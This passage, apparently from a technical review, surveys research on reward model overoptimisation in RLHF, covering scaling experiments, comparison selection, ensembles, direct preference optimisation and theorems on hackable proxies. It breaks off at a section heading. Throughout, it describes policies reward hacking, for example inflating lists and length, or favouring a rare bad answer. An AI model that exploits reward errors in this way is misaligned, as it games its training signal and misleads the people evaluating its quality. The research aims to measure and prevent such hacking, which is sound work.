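With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted new labels barely better than chance. Assigning each answer a 50% chance of winning gives a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the loss at 0.684 and didn't raise the gold reward, so repeated training was no substitute for new comparisons.

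The figure of 2,000 isn't a general minimum. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons, but each of their reward models had to recognise only one behaviour, while those at OpenAI had to score answers to a wide range of instructions. Larger reward models didn't pass the threshold noticeably sooner, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradict this.

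Beyond the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly than larger reward models did. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on new labels are equally robust to optimisation, whether size or data got them to that loss. If so, a developer who is short of labels can partly compensate with a larger reward model. This would fit the summarisation results, in which doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy more than doubling the number of labels did.

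Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and improved less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes is limited evidence. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for systems that can.

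The KL penalty, the usual protection against overoptimisation, worked like stopping the training early. The team switched it off in most experiments and varied it in one. A higher penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. The proxy reward at a given distance did rise, which made the proxy a less reliable guide to the gold reward. The team cautions that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

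### Choosing which comparisons to collect

These experiments randomly sampled the policy's answers to form pairs for labelling. Labels on many such pairs provide little information. For example, if a prompt asks whether a text is positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." conveys almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. Christiano and colleagues had already tried to pick informative pairs in 2017, with mixed results.

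*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reported better results with a simulated judge. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 answers, an algorithm picked two of them, and a simulator built on a much larger model chose between the two. The team did not train the policy and used the reward model only to select the best of 100 answers. Their most efficient algorithm needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the results from 30,000 randomly chosen pairs.

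That algorithm, called double Thompson sampling, keeps ten small reward models that score answers slightly differently. It picks a model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different answer to compare with the first. Labels therefore go to answers that might be the best. Another algorithm picked the pair on which the reward models disagreed most. It did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept requesting labels for answers that earlier comparisons had shown to be poor.

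A later system from the same group trains the policy as well, and it does choose the most disputed pair. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. The policy, a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion parameters, writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model has 100 small extra networks, each of which gives its own prediction of which answer would win. For each prompt, the algorithm finds the pair of answers on which the 100 predictions vary most.
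3. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned from real human feedback, chooses between the two answers.
4. The algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy, and the next 64 prompts go to the updated policy.

Picking disputed pairs may work better here than in the 2024 study because the answers come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are plainly bad. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

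With earlier methods that updated the policy this often, the policy tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The training signal is the reward model's predicted probability that an answer wins, minus one half. If answer A has a 73% chance of beating answer B, A gets +0.23 and B gets −0.23. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With a nudge of 0.05, the signals would be +0.28 and −0.18. Slower learning, or going back to a version from before the collapse, also avoided the problem but produced worse policies.

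With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched the win rate of a conventional method that used 200,000. That method collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's answers, then trained the reward model and the policy once. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from both comparing the current policy's answers and choosing the pairs well. Updating the policy continuously, without any special choice of pairs, also did much better than the conventional method.

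The paper's most striking number, a thousandfold saving in comparisons, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves to a point where a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the old one. The experiments stopped at 200,000 comparisons, so the old method's curve extends to 5,000 times as many as were tested. A small error in the fit could greatly change the estimated saving.

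*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), better shows how much choosing comparisons helps by itself, because all the methods it compares collect fresh labels. Its algorithm, DEPO, gives extra weight to pairs unlike those already labelled. After three rounds, its win rate was 74.1%, against 72.5% for a method without this feature. On a broader set of prompts, the figures were 92.8% and 91.2%. The difference was larger in programming, where the labels came from running the code. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5%. These are real improvements, but they are far from a tenfold saving in labels.

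### Errors in the simulated judge

In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues, the same simulator labelled the training pairs and picked the winners in the final evaluation. The study can therefore measure how many labels a policy needs to score well with the simulator, but it can't detect the simulator's errors. If the simulator overrates long answers, a policy that learns this preference from 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 counts as ten times more efficient.

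Most experiments of this kind have this problem, including two of the tests of DEPO. Gao and colleagues name it as the main limitation of their work, and their riddle about what is full of holes but holds water illustrates it. With 30,000 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was a pothole, and it included a discussion of damage to passing vehicles. The gold model gave this wrong answer 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as an improvement.

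Researchers can partly measure how closely a simulator resembles people. The simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues used agreed with about 75% of the human choices in Anthropic's comparison data. Much of the remaining quarter may be disagreement among people, which no simulator could predict. Random disagreement averages out as labels accumulate, but more labels make it easier for the reward model to learn any error that the simulator makes consistently.

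The savings may still carry over to human labels. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulator, like people, makes far more complex choices than the policy could. People would probably also give more informative answers about pairs that differ in substance. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with human labels and human graders to find out whether the saving would still be tenfold.

### Using several reward models

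Better-chosen comparisons give the reward model more to learn from. Another approach is to expect the reward model to make mistakes and try to stop the policy from exploiting them. If several reward models have different errors, an answer that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the rest.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold model of seven billion parameters. They trained groups of five reward models on identical comparisons, varying only the final layer's random initial weights and the order of the data. In some experiments they also reversed a random quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

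They combined the five reward models' scores in three ways. Suppose four models give an answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The first method takes the average, which is 2 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second, so it picks the answer that one model probably overrates. The second method takes the lowest score, which is 1 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second, so it picks the second answer. The third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the variance, the scores are 0 and 1.5, so this method also picks the second answer.

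For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three methods raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but plain averaging overoptimised with the noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious methods reduced it but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty twenty times as large, and the policy improved much less. The penalty may therefore be more useful than it looked in the OpenAI experiments, at least when combined with an ensemble.

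The conclusion was less encouraging when the labels came from people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers. To study how different the members of an ensemble need to be, they pretrained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed, and made five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

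The reward models were all about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more when used to select answers. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. In best-of-n summarisation, ensembles of models with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the starting policy, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

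Bai and colleagues compared two reward models to detect overoptimisation, but both models had the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the comparison may therefore have understated the problem.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of the chatbot answers in the human comparisons and were no more common among the preferred answers than the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims contains fewer mistakes. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

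The choice of evaluator also affected how serious the problem looked. The team used two evaluators, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons and a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more cases in which further training made answers worse. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward model can share its mistakes and so fail to detect that answers have got worse.

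*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. If the errors of an ensemble's members average out to zero, a large enough ensemble leads to the policy the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the ensemble leads to the policy the biased reward would produce, however many members it has.

The computing resources an ensemble needs are a lesser obstacle. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared reward model and obtained gold rewards similar to those from three separate reward models. But sharing more of the network makes the ensemble's members less likely to make different errors.

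### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model, but this does not necessarily stop policies from exploiting errors in the reward. For each comparison, this method and others like it raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. The change in an answer's probability serves as its reward.

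Direct alignment algorithms overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people. As the team let the policies move further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell, as it does when a policy is trained against a reward model.

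The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the result doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' formula is the right one.

Policies under weak constraints often reached their best win rate after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse as they trained on the rest. This decline doesn't imply that the later labels were bad, because each additional comparison also moved the policy further from its starting point, and past some distance the harm from that movement outweighed the benefit of the added information.

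Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because many different policies fit the same comparisons equally well, including policies that shift probability to answers nobody compared. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. The IPO method, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and the rejected answer instead of widening it indefinitely, was also less prone to the decline. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it and may have made it worse.

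How accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted human choices had almost no relation to the quality of its answers, so a developer who trains this way can't rely on that accuracy to decide when to stop. Leaving out the reward model also didn't save labels when Asghari and colleagues tried it. Their best version without a reward model improved on the conventional method but fell well short of their system with one.

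### Fresh labels and other recent remedies

Another common remedy is to collect fresh comparisons for each round of training, as Anthropic and Meta did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that the gold reward rises by βd log k if the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, and α and β stay the same. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth adds only 0.29βd, so each extra round adds less.

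Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment over four rounds, with a gold model labelling answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but with most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method they tried.

Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds led to much higher gold rewards than those trained only on the latest. Christiano and colleagues had done the opposite on Atari, discarding older comparisons. It's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from variety, because by the fourth round the pooled data was also four times as large. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also made a large difference and gave reliable results. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to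 recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

New labels aren't always available, so some recent methods work with the reward model a developer already has. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), builds on how current algorithms train on several answers to one prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The worst errors put an answer on the wrong side of the average, because training then reinforces an answer it should suppress.

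For each answer, the method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the answer's score from one side of the average to the other. The smaller the change, the less weight the answer gets in training. In tests with a gold model on summaries and general instructions, the method had a higher win rate than an ensemble and several other remedies in most settings. It needs no additional reward models and no access to the original comparisons. But a score can be stable and still wrong, as with the ensembles that overrated lists, and the method would give an answer with such a score full weight.

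*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of trusted scores to set how strongly to optimise and how much weight to give each of several models. These scores can come from reference answers for mathematics problems, but people would have to provide them for most other tasks. Some of the labelling budget would then go towards deciding how far to trust the reward model instead of towards training it.

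Other remedies make the reward more detailed, which leaves fewer ways for a bad answer to score as well as a good one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that replace a single overall score with separate scores for different qualities, judgements of individual steps, or a rubric (a list of criteria that an answer should meet).

However, rubrics can also be overoptimised. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained with rubrics on medical questions and tested on a different set of health questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper's remedy is to leave out part of the rubric during training so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

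## What the mathematics says about few comparisons and imperfect rewards

Theorems about RLHF address how much a policy can gain from a limited number of comparisons and how badly training can go when the learned reward is slightly wrong. Experiments with simulated judges show what happened to particular models under particular settings, whereas a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including reward models that nobody has built. A theorem may have little bearing on a system that breaks its assumptions.

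### What one comparison can reveal

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If a developer can already predict the choice with 95% confidence, the label carries at most 0.29 bits, and at 99% confidence, at most 0.08 bits.

Singling out one of the roughly 10^45 possible ten-token answers takes about 150 bits. In the best case, about 150 comparisons would be enough, because each would rule out half of the remaining candidates. In the worst case, knowing how good one answer is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Each comparison then rules out only its loser, so finding the best answer takes nearly 10^45 comparisons.

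The number of labels needed therefore depends mostly on how much a reward model can infer about answers that nobody compared. The theorems below reach different conclusions mainly because they make very different assumptions about this.

### When the reward has a simple form

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make an optimistic assumption. They suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its final layer. Only the d weights remain to be learned. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

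C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit, and twice as many features need roughly twice as many comparisons. The number of possible answers doesn't appear at all, which is why a modest set of labels can be enough.

However, this error counts only the ways in which the compared answers differed. Suppose in every pair, both answers contain a list or neither does. The labels then contain no information about how much people value lists, so the weight on lists can be completely wrong while the measured error is close to zero.

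A policy trained on such a reward can fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the policy that picks the highest fitted reward falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward is fitted to. In a simpler example, suppose people have compared A with B a thousand times but C with B only once, and C is really one point worse than B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C still has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, it has a perfect record, so the fit raises its reward as far as the limits allow. The policy then picks C, and another thousand comparisons of A and B wouldn't correct the mistake.

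Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy, in which the policy maximises the fitted reward minus a deduction that is larger for answers whose features the comparisons cover poorly. In the example, C would lose most of its apparent advantage. In their four-answer case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that, when the comparisons cover the best policy's answers well, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Pessimism can't find an excellent answer unlike anything the labellers saw, because the guarantee extends only to policies that the data cover.

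Nobody can apply the exact deduction to a large neural network, whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute. It is a rough substitute because it depends on how likely the starting policy was to write an answer, not on how many similar answers people compared. The ensembles that deduct points when reward models disagree come closer to the theory.

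The same analysis supports comparing answers that differ in ways earlier comparisons covered poorly, because developers learn the most from those comparisons. The DEPO algorithm chooses answers in a similar way. The analysis also supports fitting the whole ranking when people rank several answers at once, rather than splitting it into pairs as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both methods converge to the right weights, but fitting the whole ranking uses large amounts of data more efficiently.

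### Why lopsided comparisons waste labels

The constant C grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Widening that range from between −1 and 1 to between −5 and 5 raises the relevant factor from about 5 to about 150, and multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 870.

The cause is that the Bradley–Terry formula flattens out when one answer is far better than the other. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 9, and each is compared with a poor answer whose reward is 0. The better answer loses about one comparison in 22,000, and the other loses about one in 8,100, so telling them apart this way takes tens of thousands of labels. If the two good answers are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to identify it.

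Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that the same problem affected the guarantees of all earlier methods that collect new comparisons during training. Many of those methods compared the current policy's answer with one from the starting policy or another weaker policy. As training progresses, the current policy's answer nearly always wins, even when it is far from the best possible, so the labels provide less and less guidance. The difficulty is greatest for questions with one correct solution, where people's preferences are almost unanimous.

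Chen and colleagues developed an algorithm whose required number of comparisons grows only as a power of the reward range, disproving an earlier conjecture that exponential growth might be unavoidable. The algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent for a while, then makes that policy the next opponent, so the two answers in a pair stay fairly close in quality. It also explores answers that might have a high chance of beating the opponent, instead of answers that might have a high reward.

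*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that the earlier methods can be this inefficient, so their weak guarantees weren't only a product of loose analysis. In one example, three answers have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm analysed favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference answer, here the best one, but it draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. If it misses the best answer early on, it can keep comparing the two bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about their rewards relative to the best one.

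The policy then has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point short of the best result for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the assumed range of rewards divided by the KL penalty. With three possible answers, a range of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per nat, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan avoid this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their guarantee has no exponential term, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of possible answers, so it can't directly explain how language models are trained.

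These results give a theoretical reason to have labellers compare answers of similar quality from recent policies. This worked well for Anthropic's assistant, even though its reward models predicted the labellers' choices less accurately on such pairs. A choice that is hard to predict can carry more information, as long as the labeller can tell the answers apart.

### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the labels

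A guarantee for one algorithm does not show whether another could get better results from the same labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) therefore looked for a limit that applies to every algorithm.

Their model contains a large collection of possible answers. Each has a true reward, which comes independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs for comparison without knowing the rewards or which prompts will come up later. The starting policy ignores rewards, so its answers average μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed K nats. Its gain, meaning its average true reward minus μ, is then at most

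σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two steps. The first uses only the KL budget. Because the starting policy ignores rewards, the rewards of its answers follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can move when a distribution changes by K nats. For every positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

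The second step uses only the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Choosing an answer that nobody compared brings no gain on average, because its expected reward is μ. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared answer that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared answers are suitable. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A small correction for prompts that no compared answer suits replaces N with 1 + 2pM. Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies.

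The ceiling is highest when p is 1, which means that every compared answer would suit every prompt.

| Comparisons | log(1 + 2M), the largest useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by only 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ above average. The difference in rarity is much larger, since about one in 20,000 of the starting policy's answers is at least 3.9σ above average, but only about one in 28 million is at least 5.4σ above. If only one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, the two ceilings drop to 2.5σ and 4.5σ.

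Within this model, the ceiling can't be much higher than the best achievable gain. Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once and choose the highest-ranked suitable answer that the KL budget allows. For large M and K, the gain from this method is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Random labelling mistakes of the Bradley–Terry kind don't change the ceiling, although reaching the same gain may take more labels.

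The bound also suggests how far to let a policy move, since a KL budget much larger than log(pM) can't bring further gain. For the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest useful budget would be 11.8 nats, and the policies behind the main results had moved 14 and 18 nats. The similarity may be a coincidence, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

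The theorem shows that when the proxy reward equals the best possible estimate of the true reward given the labels, further optimisation eventually stops raising the true reward but does not lower it. The fall in the gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a worse proxy, one that scores some answers higher than the evidence supports.

### The test with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

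Aouad and colleagues then tested whether gains grow this slowly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the judge and supplied the gold reward. The proxies were reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers, forming 300 separate pairs, for each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any number of answers.

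For the smallest proxy, the team fitted four curves to the results of ten training runs. R² measures how much of the variation a curve accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It hardly separates √(log M) from log M, because the two curves look almost the same over this range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit when the labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted very slightly better. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, which reweighted the same answers without training a policy, barely changed the results.

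The team increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore measures the benefit of adding prompts. Adding more labels to the same prompts could have a different effect, as it did for Hou and colleagues' mathematics reward models.

The fit gives the theorem only limited support. In the proof, a policy gains nothing on average by choosing an answer that nobody compared, but every test answer in the experiment was new. The whole gain therefore came from generalisation, which the theory represents only loosely through p. A reward model that generalises well could exceed the theoretical ceiling, because its comparisons provide information about far more than 2M answers. Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, where every comparison helps to score every answer with the same features, and real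 reward models lie between the two.

Real rewards also weren't normally distributed. For the four prompts the team examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side, so outstanding answers were probably scarcer than the theory assumes. A longer tail on the high side would make them more common and additional comparisons more valuable. The theorem also doesn't cover choosing pairs adaptively, which produced much of the saving in other experiments. Nobody has tested the curve with human labels.

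### When errors are pure noise

The ceiling is the best result the labels could support. In practice, policies train on a proxy with errors, the simplest of which is random noise. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Random noise leads to a mild form of this problem called regressional Goodhart.

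Suppose the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise. Both have a mean of 0 and a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with a given proxy reward has, on average,

gold reward = proxy reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If signal and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but stronger selection still produces better answers. If better training cut the noise variance to a quarter of the signal variance, the fraction would rise to 80%.

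Unlike this mild noise, rare large errors can make the gold reward fall, even if they occur at random. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward for 999 answers in 1,000, and that the remaining answer gets ten extra points whatever its quality. Answers with a proxy reward of 3 are very good, but almost all answers with a proxy reward of 10 received the extra points, and their average gold reward is close to 0. Mild selection on the proxy therefore raises the gold reward as intended, but strong selection loses that gain.

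### A rare bad answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of the same danger when the error is systematic. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature that people reward although it has no value in itself, perhaps a confident tone. A prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
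|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, the proxy looks reliable. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92% of randomly sampled pairs of different answers. Its one serious error is that it scores the bad answer slightly higher than the good one.

The usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty per nat, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Applying this formula to the three answers shows how their probabilities change as the penalty weakens.

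| Penalty per nat | Good answer | Bad answer | Average true quality | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.552 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.594 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.617 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.625 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.634 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.40 | 0.640 |

Three possible answers are enough to reproduce the rise and fall in true quality seen in experiments. At first, training mostly replaces the middling answer with the good one. Once the middling answer has gone, training can raise the proxy reward only by replacing the good answer with the bad one. True quality falls from 0.86 to 0.40 while the proxy reward rises by 0.023.

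The KL penalty gives limited protection against rare answers. Moving all the probability to an answer that started at 2% produces a KL divergence of only 3.9 nats. A policy allowed 14 nats could always give an answer that started with a probability of about one in a million. At the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, 0.02 per nat, a bad answer that starts out a million times rarer than a good one matches it after the penalty if the reward model wrongly scores it 0.28 points higher.

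Real training stops well short of this exact solution. A policy that writes 256,000 answers during training, as InstructGPT did, will probably never write a particular one-in-a-million answer, so it can't learn to prefer it. But training can make an already common feature far more common, as happened with lists in the ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. By the formula, a feature goes from 8% of answers to half if answers with it score higher than those without it by only 2.4 times the penalty per nat. The policy writes such answers often during training, so a small error in their scores is enough to make the feature dominant.

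### Proxies that no policy can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an incomplete proxy can still avoid such traps. They call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward, and hackable otherwise.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. A proxy can also ignore small differences in value and remain unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3,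 the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases disappear when the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second earns almost twice the true reward.

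Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums both vary but don't always rise and fall together, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. But any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, with neither reward giving every policy the same value.

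Language models choose their words at random, so in practice every learned reward model is hackable by this definition. The definition is therefore a poor guide to which reward models are dangerous. The theorem proves that a harmful change exists but doesn't show that training would find it. For example, training a robot that does nothing on the proxy that ignores the kitchen leads it to clean two rooms out of three, which is a clear improvement. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation. They still conclude that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as goals to maximise.

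### Low error and high correlation

In the three-answer example, a sufficiently accurate reward model leads to a good policy, but the accuracy must be very high. If a reward model ranks the good answer above the middling one, any mistake about the bad answer affects at least 3.8% of randomly sampled pairs of different answers, so an error rate below 3.8% means that it ranks all three correctly. But if the bad answer's starting probability were 0.01% instead of 2%, a model that ranked it first would be wrong on only about 0.04% of pairs, and strong optimisation would still end at the bad answer.

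Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general versions of both points in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given distribution of test data, a low enough expected error in the reward model guarantees that the resulting policy is close to the best one. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

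This matters more when training can reach rarer answers. A test of 1,000 comparisons will probably contain no example of a fault that affects one pair in 10,000, yet training can make that fault common in the policy's answers. New comparisons of those answers help because they include such faults.

The theorems of Skalse and Fluri concern the worst case. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what developers care about, by comparing the trained policy with an existing one, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward over the existing policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the existing policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the existing policy.

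Under this definition, the robot that ends up cleaning two rooms instead of none isn't reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this makes the test less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that its method of correcting a proxy produces one that isn't hackable by this definition.

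Correlation alone does not give this protection. In Gans's example, the correlation between proxy reward and true quality is 0.88, yet full optimisation lowers true quality from 0.74 to 0.40. The correlation mainly reflects the answers that the starting policy usually gives, and the bad answer was too rare to affect it much. With a penalty of 0.01, however, optimising the same proxy produces a better policy than the starting one. Under the definition, this proxy is hackable, but a developer who optimised moderately would benefit from it.

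### Random and systematic errors

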